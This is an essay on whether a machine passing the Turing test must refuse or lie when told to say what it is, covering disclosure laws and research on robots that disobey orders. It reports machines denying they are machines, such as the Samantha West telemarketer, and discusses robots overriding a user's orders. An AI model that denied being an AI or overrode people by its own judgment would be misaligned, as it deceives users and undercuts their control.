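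An interrogator could catch an unconditionally obedient machine by typing, "Write the word 'teapot' four hundred times." Most people would decline or stop after a few, but the machine would type all four hundred. The interrogator would not have to ask what it was, so the trick would work even on a machine that did not know it was a machine.

Refusing too much would also reveal a machine. Suppose humans carry out an order with probability *r*, and the machine does so with probability *m*. By Bayes' rule, compliance multiplies the odds that the witness is a machine by *m*/*r*, and refusal multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *r*). If half of all humans would comply, a machine that always complies doubles the odds each time. Three such orders raise the odds from even to eight to one, assuming that humans decide about each order independently. But if nine in ten humans would name their favourite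 film when told to, a machine that always declines multiplies the odds by ten with one refusal. The response gives the interrogator evidence unless *m* equals *r*, so the machine has to refuse the same orders as people do, and about as often.

### The sonnet and the sum

In Turing's specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Turing doesn't say whether the witness is a person or a machine. He included the dialogue to show how many subjects an interrogator could raise, and the refusal is just one natural answer. The witness then attempts an addition, says it plays chess, and solves a chess problem after fifteen seconds.

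The witness could have been just as convincing if it had written the sonnet. Later in the paper, Turing imagines a machine defending a sonnet it has written. An examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. So Turing's text supports the claim that a witness may refuse, but not that it must refuse any particular request.

Giving a wrong sum on purpose is a different kind of disobedience, because the witness seems to be doing what the interrogator asked. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault stops a machine from behaving as designed, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine working as designed produces something false. A machine that gives wrong sums on purpose makes only errors of conclusion. Turing thought that a real fault would probably lead the machine to choose an unsuitable mistake.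 A person adding two five-digit numbers might easily get one digit wrong, but wouldn't answer 12.

The order to say truthfully what it is resembles the order to do a sum more than the order to write a sonnet, because a human witness has no reason to refuse it. A machine that typed "I'd rather not say" would arouse suspicion. To pass, it has to disobey by lying, typing "I'm human" while seeming to obey. This differs from the open refusal that people may be picturing when they like the idea of a machine that can say no.

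### A machine that does its homework

Turing also described how a machine might come to obey someone. Near the end of the 1950 paper, he proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, partly through punishments and rewards. Punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and reward makes it more likely to. Turing thought this would be far too slow by itself, because each signal carries so little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". So the teacher also needs a language for giving the machine orders.

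In one version of the proposal, the machine has a system of logic built in, and its store consists largely of definitions and propositions. The propositions have different kinds of status. Some are well-established facts, for example, while others are conjectures or statements given by an authority. Some propositions are imperatives, and when one of these becomes well established, the machine automatically does what it prescribes. Turing's example works like this:

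1. The teacher says, "Do your homework now."
2. The machine records, as a well-established fact, that the teacher said this.
3. Its store already contains another well-established fact, that everything the teacher says is true.
4. From these two facts it derives the imperative "Do your homework now", which becomes well established too.
5. The machine starts its homework, because its makers constructed it to act on such imperatives.

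A logician might object to the fourth step because an order is neither true nor false. Turing expected such complaints and said that the machine's reasoning need not satisfy the most exacting logicians.

The machine has no freedom at the fifth step, but the third step mentions only the teacher. If an interrogator types "Tell me truthfully what you are", the machine can be certain that the interrogator typed this and still have no reason to act on it, because its store doesn't contain the proposition that everything the interrogator says is true. So a machine can obey one person automatically without having to obey another. In a Turing test, the teacher could be whoever set up the game, which would give the same result as ranked obedience.

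An interrogator could gain a teacher's authority in several ways. The real teacher might say, "Do whatever the interrogator tells you." The interrogator might claim to be the teacher, which would work if the machine accepted the claim as well established. Turing also allowed the machine to reach conclusions by scientific induction, so it might generalise from a series of truthful interrogators and start to believe them all.

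To make the machine obey everybody, its makers could have it store the proposition that everything any human says is true. But an interrogator who typed "You are a human being" would then give the machine a false belief about itself, and if it acted on that belief when ordered to tell the truth, it would honestly deny being a machine. It would also end up with contradictory beliefs as soon as two people disagreed. Unconditional obedience therefore needs a mechanism that lets the machine carry out an order without believing everything the speaker says.

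A machine's learnt obedience may not last, either. Turing remarks that learnt processes never produce a completely certain result, because if they did, the machine couldn't unlearn them. If a teacher often said false things, the pupil might stop trusting the teacher and therefore stop obeying, though Turing doesn't discuss this case.

### Discipline, initiative and Lovelace's objection

Turing suggested in 1950 that intelligent behaviour presumably involves a departure from "the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", though a slight one that doesn't lead to random behaviour or pointless loops. He had drawn a similar contrast in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He argued there that an untrained mind needs both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. His extreme example of discipline was a universal machine, which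 can carry out any set of instructions that a computer can follow. He used "initiative" to mean whatever else intelligence requires.

Someone can show a lot of initiative while carrying out orders. A secretary who reorganises the files without being asked may never refuse to do anything. If "disciplined" meant "obedient to people", Turing would be saying that an intelligent machine sometimes disobeys them, but his own examples in 1950 are about choosing between steps in an argument. The rules of logic permit many steps at each stage, and a brilliant reasoner picks better ones than a "footling" reasoner. A machine might use this sort of initiative to find an especially convincing way to confess.

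Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform suggests an objection to this view. If a machine does what its programmers have ordered, then a machine that refuses an interrogator's order is still obeying its programmers, and its refusal shows no independence. Turing noticed that people often strengthened the remark to say that a machine can *only* do what people know how to order it to do. He pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence doesn't contain the word "only", so it sets no limit on what machines can do.

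Turing answered the stronger version partly from his own experience. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict new outputs from earlier ones. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

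A machine can follow its program exactly and still refuse an order that its makers expected it to obey. But another machine could type the same refusal because a programmer wrote it in advance. The interrogator, who sees only the text, can't easily tell the two apart.

### How judges responded to refusals and silence

In live Turing tests, a few programs have done well while refusing questions or not answering at all. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) includes several conversations from the 2014 competition in which Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old boy, fooled a third of the judges. One judge, a robotics expert, asked it six questions, and it declined to answer three. When asked its weight, it said its grandfather had taught it not to disclose information about itself. When asked about its qualifications, it said, "I'm not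 gonna tell you." In the same game, the judge also questioned a human, who answered everything. The judge knew that one of the two was a machine but decided that both were human.

Declining to answer didn't help a human witness in another game at the same event. When the judge asked for a name, the witness replied "i dont kno", and gave much the same answer when asked again later. The judge decided that the witness was a machine. The program in that game, JFred, kept replying, often with nonsense, and the judge took it for an American man. Warwick and Shah chose these conversations as illustrations, so the conversations can't show how often refusing helps. They do show that a judge can mistake a machine's refusals for a human's, and the reverse.

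Warwick and Shah (2016), in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, considered whether a machine could pass by staying silent, as some machines did. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves. In their tests, each judge talked to a human and a machine for five minutes and could mark each as "human", "machine" or "unsure".

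In 2014 the program Cleverbot sent one judge only blank replies. The judge asked whether no response was an answer and finally marked the program "unsure". In 2008 judges had also marked another program, Brother Jerome, "unsure" in four of its twelve games. In one of these four, it never replied to a question about Mozart. In the others that Warwick and Shah transcribed, it typed only a few fragments. One judge noted "technical issues", and another complained of not getting enough information.

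Warwick and Shah think technical faults caused the silences. But they also treat Turing's 70% forecast as a pass mark and count "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine. By that standard Brother Jerome passed, since it went unidentified four times in twelve, which is more than 30%, though they say it would be churlish to claim this. A silent machine could pass in the same way, and so could an empty room, since removing the computer wouldn't change the conversation. Warwick and Shah conclude that silence can't be a sign of thought, because otherwise people would have to agree that stones think. They call the possibility of passing by silence a serious flaw in the test.

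The flaw depends heavily on the scoring. A judge who can't answer "unsure" has to pick one witness as the human, and would presumably pick the one who is talking. Warwick and Shah accept that a judge who is certain about the human could work out what the silent witness is, but the judge who talked to Cleverbot correctly identified the human in the same game and remained unsure about Cleverbot. Turing also says in his description of the game that a witness must answer, so a machine that types nothing may be breaking the rules.

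Warwick and Shah consider and reject a time limit on replies, which would cancel any conversation in which a witness is silent for fifteen or twenty seconds. They argue that Turing set no such limit and that it would force human witnesses to behave more mechanically. A machine could also get round it by sending a full stop, which Brother Jerome did once. They also think it would be unscientific to throw out results that the experimenters dislike.

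Hector Levesque, a computer scientist not involved in the research, was less troubled. He said in Scientific American's *Robots Could Hack Turing Test by Keeping Silent* that the test measures whether a machine can fool an interrogator, and that some ways of doing so have little to do with intelligence.

Warwick and Shah also imagine a judge who asks a witness's age five times. The witness first suggests that the question is rude, then says that it won't answer, and then stops replying. This silence looks like a decision because the witness has shown that it understood the question and has given a reason for not answering. Cleverbot's blank replies look like a decision only to someone who already believes that Cleverbot can make one.

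### The case of Samantha West

In December 2013, a cheerful voice calling itself Samantha West phoned Michael Scherer, the head of *TIME* magazine's Washington bureau, to sell health insurance. Scherer asked whether it was a real person or a computer. Miller and Nicks (2013) report in *Meet the Robot Telemarketer Who Denies She's A Robot* that the voice laughed and said it was real. It then failed to understand a question about which vegetable is in tomato soup, and when Scherer asked what day yesterday was, it complained of a bad connection. Other reporters called back, heard the same answers delivered in exactly the same way, and concluded that they were talking to a robot.

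In TIME's *Robot Telemarketer Employer*, a reporter also tried an order. He said, "Just say, 'I'm not a robot.' Please," and the voice replied, "I'm a real person." Most people could easily repeat a short sentence, if only to end the conversation. The voice had already claimed to be a real person, so leaving out the requested sentence hid almost nothing. The omission suggested that the voice came from a set of recordings that didn't include that sentence.

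The company behind the calls then gave a different explanation. A representative told TIME that a person outside the United States was on the line during each call, playing recorded clips so that people with strong accents could talk to American customers. Consumerist's *That Pre-Recorded Voice Isn't Really A Robot* (2014) reported a similar account from the journalist Alexis Madrigal, who suggested calling Samantha West "a cyborg". TIME's reporters remained doubtful because their calls had not sounded like conversations between two people. An employee had also told them earlier that the company didn't use robot calls at all, so the company's statements were not the best evidence.

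If the company's explanation is true, a real person said "I'm a real person" by playing a recording of somebody else's voice. That person may have been willing to say "I'm not a robot" but had no button for it, so a human's inability to follow an order would have sounded like a machine avoiding one. This was a sales call, but an interrogator in a Turing test faces the same problem, because a witness that doesn't follow an order may have refused or may have no way to comply.

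### Imitated and reasoned refusal

A program imitates refusal when it types "I never could write poetry" because a programmer stored the sentence or because people often reply that way when asked for a sonnet. In a reasoned refusal, the machine checks, for example, whether it can carry out the order or whether doing so would hurt anyone, and bases its answer on the result. Both kinds of refusal can produce the same words, but an interrogator can distinguish them by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the answer changes sensibly.

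Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who study interaction between humans and robots, have built a robot that refuses for reasons. In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), they proposed that a robot should accept an order only if it passes checks of five kinds:

- **Knowledge:** does the robot know how to do it?
- **Capacity:** is it physically able to do it?
- **Priority and timing:** can it do it now, given its other goals?
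- **Social role:** does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to do it?
- **Permissibility:** would doing it break any rule or principle, such as a rule about safety?

In one demonstration, a person tells a small robot standing on a table to walk forward. The robot refuses because it would fall off the edge. The person promises to catch it, and it walks. This change is good evidence that the robot refused because of the danger of falling. In another demonstration, the robot declines to walk into an obstacle, and the person tells it to turn off its obstacle detection. It refuses again because that person doesn't have the authority to give that order.

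A machine in a Turing test could apply the same checks to an order to say truthfully what it is. The order passes the first two if the machine has correct information about itself. The third may give it a reason to refuse, since confessing would end the game it was told to play. The fourth depends on what, if anything, it owes an interrogator. The fifth could support either obeying or refusing, because the machine's principles might forbid both spoiling an experiment and lying. Being able to refuse for reasons therefore doesn't guarantee that the machine will keep up the pretence, since it might decide that it should refuse the order to play the game instead.

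A machine can pass a short test by merely imitating refusals, as Eugene Goostman's weak excuse about its grandfather suggests. A longer examination, like the one Turing imagined for the sonnet-writing machine, would be harder to pass this way. If a witness says that it can't write poetry, the interrogator can offer to supply the rhymes, ask for a limerick, or point out that it has just made a joke that scans. A witness that has a reason for refusing should be able to respond, but one with a stored excuse will sooner or later repeat itself or say something that doesn't fit.

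Some human refusals would do badly in such an examination too. People often say no because they are tired or dislike someone's tone, then make up a better reason when pressed. A machine that always had an excellent reason might seem less human than one that sometimes said "I just don't feel like it". The Turing test measures whether refusals look human, so it is a poor way to find out whether a machine refuses for good reasons.

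### When a disobedient robot serves people better

There may be reasons to want a machine that can refuse even when nobody is testing it. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model to compare a robot that simply follows a person's orders with one that treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. They found that no robot can do better than the obedient one if the person always gives the right order, but that the second robot can do better if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

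A small example with invented numbers shows why. A passenger wants the quicker of two routes home. The same route is quicker every evening, but the passenger isn't sure which one it is and orders the right one 80% of the time, independently each evening. An obedient car takes the quicker route 80% of the time. A second car remembers the orders and, on the third evening, takes whichever route the passenger has ordered more often. It takes the quicker route if at least two of the three orders are right, which has a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. The second car disobeys only when the third order contradicts two earlier ones that agree. This happens 16% of the time, and in four out of five of these cases disobeying gets the passenger the quicker route.

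The advantage can disappear if the robot has a mistaken model of what the person cares about. Suppose the passenger changes the route on the third evening to stop at a chemist's. A car designed on the assumption that only speed matters will override this sensible order and drive past the shop. Milli and colleagues found that robots could perform worse when their models were mistaken, including when the models left out something the person values. They suggest that a robot should sometimes disobey an order but err on the side of obedience.

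This result weakens the assumption that a good machine would obey every order, but it gives only limited support for a machine hiding what it is. The robot in the model disobeys to give the person more of what they want. An interrogator who has chosen to play the game might prefer a proper contest to an easy confession, and then a machine could serve the interrogator by bluffing. But if the interrogator really wants to know, a machine that lies because it assumes people prefer a good game makes the same mistake as the car that drove past the chemist's.

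### Fair play for machines

Claiming that a machine that passes the test deserves the freedom to refuse goes a step further. The best place to look for support in Turing's work is his 1947 London lecture, in which he said that "fair play must be given to the machine". He was answering people who used mathematical logic to argue that machines could not be intelligent. They argued that a machine built to decide which formulas a logical system can prove must sometimes fail to give an answer, while a human mathematician could keep looking for new methods. Turing replied that mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and that people forgive them and let them try again but would probably not do the same for a machine. If people expect a machine to be infallible, he said, it can't also be intelligent.

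*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2017) argues that scholars have neglected this passage. Estrada reads it as a complaint about double standards and thinks it explains the purpose of the imitation game. People usually judge someone to be intelligent if that person can hold a conversation. The game conceals which witness is the machine, so interrogators have to apply the same standard to both. Estrada thinks hostile interrogation in a Turing test is unfair because an intelligent human would also do poorly under it.

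Estrada's principle could support an argument that a machine that passes may refuse orders, though he doesn't make that claim himself. The argument would be that nobody punishes a human witness in the test for declining to write a sonnet, so a machine doing the same job should also be free to decline.

The principle works quite well inside Turing's parlour game. The man in the game may lie about himself, so it seems fair to let the machine that takes his place do the same.

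Outside the game, the argument needs the extra premise that a machine which can talk like a person is owed what a person is owed. Estrada's version of fair play doesn't provide it. He says that calling a standard unfair doesn't imply that the machine can think, and that different standards aren't always wrong. People might reasonably expect a driverless car to be safer than a human driver. They might also expect a machine to accept orders that a person could refuse, especially an order to stop.

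Warwick and Shah's results also raise a problem for the extra premise that passing is enough to earn a right to refuse. They hold that passing shows an ability to communicate, not human-level intelligence or consciousness. Under their scoring, which includes an "unsure" option, even an unplugged computer could earn the right. A defender of the premise could require a harder test without that option, but even a very good conversation wouldn't settle whether obeying an unwelcome order is bad for the machine, and it is hard to see how an order could wrong a machine if nothing is bad for it.

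Estrada makes a more modest proposal about rights that doesn't depend on passing any test. He suggests treating service robots, such as the delivery robots that San Francisco restricted in 2017, much like people who act for others. A lawyer has certain rights because acting for a client requires them, and a robot's rights could likewise come from its role. This might justify some refusals. For instance, a delivery robot could refuse a stranger's order to hand over a parcel, because its job is to deliver the parcel to someone else. The proposal wouldn't give the robot a general freedom to refuse the people it works for.

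Estrada worries that tying rights to a role, as he proposes, could create a permanent lower class. He notes that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, grew partly out of slavery and indentured servitude. He answers that a lawyer remains a full person while working for a client, and that a robot could move up in stages, where it might first supervise other robots and eventually act on its own behalf. A robot that got that far could refuse orders much as a person can, but its claim to do so would rest on the roles it had filled, not on having passed the Turing test.

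## The view that a machine should always say what it is

In the replies so far, whether a machine tells the interrogator what it is depends on someone's order or on the machine's freedom to refuse one. Some people think orders should not matter, and that a machine should identify itself to anyone it talks to, even if whoever set up the game has told it not to and the interrogator never asks. A machine that follows this rule will fail the Turing test.

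### Walsh's red flag

In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law that would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else. The systems would also have to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. Walsh based the idea on an 1865 British law that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of any motor vehicle.

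A machine can satisfy one part without the other. A telephone bot that has a perfect human voice but starts each call by saying "I'm an AI" satisfies the second part but perhaps not the first. A bot with a tinny voice that never says what it is satisfies only the first.

Walsh wanted machines to identify themselves to other machines too. He thought a bot negotiating the price of a car should be able to tell whether it is dealing with a salesman or the dealer's bot. This makes his rule broader than Asimov's Second Law, which gives a machine no duties to other machines.

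Walsh worried that a machine might impersonate someone people trust, or that people might expect human abilities from a machine that lacks them. He asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, and it said it could neither confirm nor deny its "current existential status". Walsh thought this answer set a dangerous precedent, though few adults would have been fooled. He was less sure that his five-year-old daughter, whose doll answered questions through Siri, would not be.

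Walsh admits that the law would have drawbacks. He says that interactive fiction and, more controversially, companions for the elderly might be more engaging if the machine could pretend to be human. The law would also cause problems for anyone running a Turing test, he says, but he expects researchers to replace tests based on deception with tests of explicit skills.

One such test asks what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." A machine could write "I am a machine" at the top of its answers and lose no marks. Walsh (2017), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, discusses this test but proposes another, in which humans and machines judge one another. To pass, a machine must recognise other machines and humans must consistently mistake it for a human, so a machine that kept Walsh's own law would fail.

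Walsh concedes that the 1865 law restricted motor vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. Parliament dropped the red flag requirement in 1896. Walsh suggests that society might likewise repeal a disclosure law once AI systems become normal, so his argument is partly about protecting people while they get used to a new technology.

### Dilov's fourth law

The Bulgarian science fiction writer Lyuben Dilov had a similar idea four decades earlier. His 1974 novel *The Road of Icarus* adds a fourth law to Asimov's three, requiring a robot to establish its identity as a robot in all cases. In the novel, the law ends designers' expensive habit of making robots as humanlike as possible and the resulting misunderstandings. Automatic Ballpoint's *The Numerous and Escalating Bulgarian Laws of Robotics* describes the setting as a generation ship made from an asteroid,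 where the characters have to consider what it means to be a man among so many machines.

If the Second Law took priority over Dilov's law, as it does over Asimov's Third Law, a robot ordered to pass as human would have to obey, and Dilov's law would only affect robots that nobody had told to hide what they were. The phrase "in all cases" suggests that Dilov meant something stronger. But then the Second Law needs another exception, because it would otherwise require robots to carry out orders that Dilov's law forbids.

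It is less clear that the fourth law should override the first. Suppose a burglar calls through the door to ask if anyone is home, and a household robot answers in a man's voice to protect the children upstairs. A robot that had to identify itself in all cases couldn't do this.

Another Bulgarian writer, Nikola Kesarovski, added a fifth law, that a robot must know it is a robot. In his story, a humanlike robot that doesn't know it is a robot kills someone with a hug. Dilov's law wouldn't help with such a robot.

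### Dennett on counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) compared machines that pass as people to forged money. He wanted the law to ban making or "passing along" counterfeit people, as it does with counterfeit banknotes. He called the companies that make these machines vandals and argued for holding them liable. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the essay at length.

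The comparison with counterfeit money explains why Dennett thought the harm would spread beyond the people who are fooled. Someone who never receives a forged note still has to check their notes. He argued that even if people learned reliable ways to expose counterfeit people, the damage to human trust would be enormous. He also thought that democracy needs informed consent, and that whoever controlled these systems could use them to distract voters, frighten them and talk them into giving up control. He added that these systems, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

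Dennett wanted AI companies to put marks in what their systems produce, comparable to the EURion constellation, a pattern on many banknotes that makes them harder to copy. He wanted the makers of phones and computers to install software that detects the marks and warns the user, and he proposed severe penalties for removing them. Unlike a rule that the machine must say what it is, this would warn the user even if the machine lied. It would probably work less well in a Turing test, where a short typed message has little room for a hidden pattern.

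Some readers of Daily Nous thought that Dennett had undermined his own philosophy. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict its behaviour. They asked why a chatbot should count as counterfeit if treating it as a person is useful. Another reader replied that whether a machine has beliefs and whether it may masquerade as a human are separate questions. This seems right, because a machine that passed the Turing test might really think, as Turing's readers have often supposed, and people could still reasonably object to its pretending to be human.

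### The machine doctor

A machine that can pass as human need not do so whenever it talks to someone. *What Use Is a Turing Chatterbox?*, a column in *Communications of the ACM* written fifty years after Turing's paper, assumes that machines have passed the test and discusses what use they would be. In one scenario, Miss Parker wakes up ill and calls an online doctor. A reassuring man in his fifties appears on the screen and introduces himself as Dr. Jekyll. Before examining her, he tells her that he is a machine and asks whether she wants to continue. She does, and in under five minutes he diagnoses flu and prescribes something for it.

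Dr. Jekyll could pass a Turing test, but he would presumably fail if he opened it with the same announcement. The announcement satisfies the second part of Walsh's law, though the first part might rule out his reassuring face.

The timing of the announcement matters too. Because Dr. Jekyll tells Miss Parker that he is a machine before he examines her, she can decide whether she wants a machine to do it. If he had waited until she asked, she might have found out only after describing her symptoms, or never.

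Knowing that he is a machine isn't enough for her to decide whether to trust him. When she feels worse the next day and calls again, a grinning chimpanzee with a stethoscope appears and claims to be the same Dr. Jekyll. She is uneasy because software can change bodies and she can't tell which "mind" she is talking to. A patient would probably also want to know who made the doctor and how often its diagnoses are right.

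### How a disclosure rule differs from obedience

An unconditionally obedient machine starts or stops identifying itself as a machine when someone orders it to. A disclosure rule takes that choice away from the people giving orders. If a shop buys a chatbot and tells it to pose as Emma from the returns desk, an obedient chatbot poses as Emma until a customer orders it to tell the truth. Under ranked obedience, it may keep posing as Emma even then. A chatbot that follows a disclosure rule tells the customer that Emma is a machine, whatever the shop wants.

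A machine could follow the rule that it must always say what it is and still be disobedient in every other way. It might tell a customer that it is a machine and then refuse to process her refund. The rule also doesn't depend on the customer having authority over the machine, since she may have a right to know what she is talking to even if she has no right to give it orders.

If a machine must identify itself when asked, the interrogator can simply ask and doesn't need to order it to tell the truth. Interrogators asked directly in 19% of Jones and Bergen's games. If a machine lost all of those games because it had to answer truthfully, it would have to win about 62% of the rest (0.50 / 0.81) to reach a 50% win rate overall. In practice, interrogators who knew about the rule would ask far more often, so the machine would lose more games.

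If the machine must identify itself at the start, it loses whatever the interrogator does.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made a version of this rule law. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, anyone who provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that those people know they are interacting with one. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few weeks earlier but left this duty unchanged. The amendment did extend the deadline for some providers to meet a separate duty in Article 50(2), to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that other software can recognise them. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

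The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. People must receive the notice no later than their first interaction. One prominent notice will usually be enough, but in riskier settings, such as AI companions or financial advice, the Commission expects reminders as well. It also expects a system to disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems, from the conversation, to be confused about it.

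A provider can't meet the duty by mentioning AI in the terms and conditions, or by calling the system an "assistant". An AI agent that books tables or negotiates contracts should also disclose whom it is acting for.

The duty falls on the provider rather than the machine or the business that uses it. The shop can't cancel it by telling the chatbot to be Emma, because the provider remains responsible for informing customers. But a company that modifies someone else's system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider. A fraudster who builds a fake grandson this way would be legally required to make it disclose that it is an AI, but he is unlikely to comply. A rule trained into the underlying model might still stop him. The Commission encourages the makers of general-purpose models to adopt such measures, but Article 50 doesn't expressly require them.

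Unlike Dilov's law, the Act doesn't require disclosure in every case. Providers needn't announce what is already obvious, such as that a character in a single-player video game is a machine. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and the Commission's examples include an AI undercover agent.

### Whether a Turing test would break the law

The exception for obvious cases wouldn't cover a Turing test, because the Commission limits it to situations in which an average person would have "almost no doubt left" about what they are talking to, and a good Turing test leaves plenty of doubt.

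The Commission wants people to know that the particular party they are talking to is artificial, and it rejects general notices such as "Services on this website use AI". Telling interrogators at the start that one of the two witnesses is a machine may therefore not be enough, even though it is true. The Commission also lists no exception for people who agree to go without the information, so a company that ran a Turing test as a paid online game could be breaking the law even if every customer had agreed not to be told which witness was the machine.

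Article 2(6) of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. In the Commission's example, which is close to a Turing test, researchers who build a system to find out whether people can tell AI from humans in spoken conversation needn't give the notice. Other rules, including those on research ethics and data protection, still apply.

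The exclusion ends if the same system is also used for another purpose, which makes tests of commercial language models harder to classify. Psychologists who run a company's model through their own website with a persona prompt have arguably built a new system for research, even though the model has many other uses. But if the "system" is taken to be the company's ordinary chatbot, the exclusion doesn't apply. The first reading fits the Commission's distinction between models and systems, but a court might prefer the second.

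### California's narrower rules

California's 2018 bot law is mainly about motive. It prohibits people from using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if they aim to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law applies to the person using the bot and doesn't require the bot to answer every question about what it is. A university's Turing test wouldn't breach it, because the experimenters aren't selling anything or seeking votes. Samantha West's insurance calls had a commercial motive, but they were made by telephone, and the law covers bots that operate online.

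A second law, which California passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must give a clear notice that it isn't. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also repeat this notice at least every three hours by default. A witness that talks to a stranger for five minutes is probably not a companion in this sense, but one that returned every evening for weeks to ask about the interrogator's day might be.

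### Anthropic's rule for Claude

A company that trains a language model can also try to teach it a disclosure rule. Anthropic included such a rule in the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. A business that builds a product on Claude may give the model another name and personality, but can't order it to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks whether it is one.

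The rule applies when someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to a machine. Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so speaking in character in a role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. If someone asks Claude to play a Victorian lighthouse keeper and then asks the keeper whether he is a machine, Claude can stay in character. But if the same person stops and writes, "Wait, is there actually someone there?", Claude should say that it is an AI.

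Whoever sets up a Turing test usually arranges the role-play, and the interrogator is the user. An interrogator who asks "Are you human?" is sincere in the sense that she wants to know. But she has read the rules and expects either witness to say yes, so she isn't sincere in the sense of expecting a truthful answer. This second sense seems closer to the point of the exception, because she accepted the role-play by joining the game, even though she didn't write it.

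Claude can't see her do this. It has only the setter's statement that the other player knows the rules, and a fraudster could write the same in his own instructions. A cautious model would therefore admit to being an AI and spoil some honest experiments, while a more trusting model would be a better witness in those experiments but could also help the fraudster. An experimenter could reduce the problem by having interrogators agree to the rules in a message sent to the model, though someone could forge that too.

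### Agreeing to be fooled

Walsh and Dennett were worried about people who don't know that they might be talking to a machine, but an interrogator in a Turing test does know. She expects one witness to mislead her, and she is deceived only about which one it is.

The test also causes little of the harm that disclosure is supposed to prevent. The EU wants people to know when they are talking to AI so that they can decide how far to trust it. An interrogator already has good reason to trust neither witness. Similarly, a bank might ask trainee cashiers to pick a real note out of a set of forgeries. Trainees who guess wrong have not been cheated, and the exercise may make them better at spotting forgeries.

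Dennett could reply that the notes should not leave the training room. A machine that learns to pass as human in a laboratory can use the same skill to sell insurance the following week, to people who haven't agreed to be deceived. This is a good reason to control what happens to the machine after the test, but a weaker reason to forbid the test, which may be how people find out that the machine needs controlling. The EU takes roughly this position by exempting research systems only while they are used for nothing else.

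Harel and Marron (2024), in *The Human-or-Machine Issue*, suggest several other situations in which people may want a machine's identity well hidden. A machine might help somebody practise dealing with human beings, including their mistakes and misunderstandings. A person might teach a learner without knowing whether it is another person or a machine. Researchers might want to compare how people behave towards humans and towards machines. Harel and Marron cite some evidence that people are briefer and less polite with chatbots and more likely to end a conversation abruptly. A trainee therapist who knew that her patient was a machine might therefore learn bad habits.

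She can agree to this without knowing which patients are machines. Her college could tell her at the start of term that some patients will be machines, and tell her at the end which ones were. This would give people most of what they want from disclosure, but it would not satisfy a rule like Walsh's that requires each machine to identify itself at the start. Jones and Bergen's test worked in much the same way.

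Many human personas don't need even this much secrecy. Someone who practises Italian with a machine playing a waiter already knows that there is no waiter. The app can say so on the first screen, and the practice works just as well. The only difficulty is if the learner asks the waiter whether he is real. Under the Commission's reading of Article 50, the system should then disclose that it is an AI, but the Commission doesn't specify that the waiter has to say it. A permanent label on the screen might be enough, and the waiter could then stay in character.

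Agreement counts only if it comes from the person who might be fooled. A user who sets up a role-play to fool a friend can't agree on the friend's behalf. Some people can't meaningfully agree at all. Walsh mentions Paro, a robot seal that carers have tried with dementia patients, and notes that some people are troubled that a patient might take it for a real seal. It would be more serious if a patient took a machine for her son. Telling her the truth might distress her every afternoon, and she might forget it by the evening, but she never agreed to a role-play.

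### The machines that keep quiet

If most machines identify themselves, people will start to assume that any caller who doesn't is human. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the callers to a household are machines and that nine in ten of these identify themselves. The chance that a caller who doesn't is a machine is then (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9%. Without the rule, it would have been 50%. The person answering is right to be less suspicious, but this helps the machines that don't identify themselves, which are likely to include the ones run by fraudsters.

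The rule need not make people worse off overall, since they now recognise nine machines in ten without having to do anything. But it protects them best from businesses that were willing to obey it. Dennett's proposal to have phones and computers detect machines would help with some of the other businesses, if detection worked. Harel and Marron ask whether interactions with human agents should also be labelled, or whether people should assume they are dealing with a human unless told otherwise. Labelling humans would make a missing label suspicious again, but a machine that lies about being human could also lie about the label, so people would need a way to check it.

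## What happened when language models sat the test

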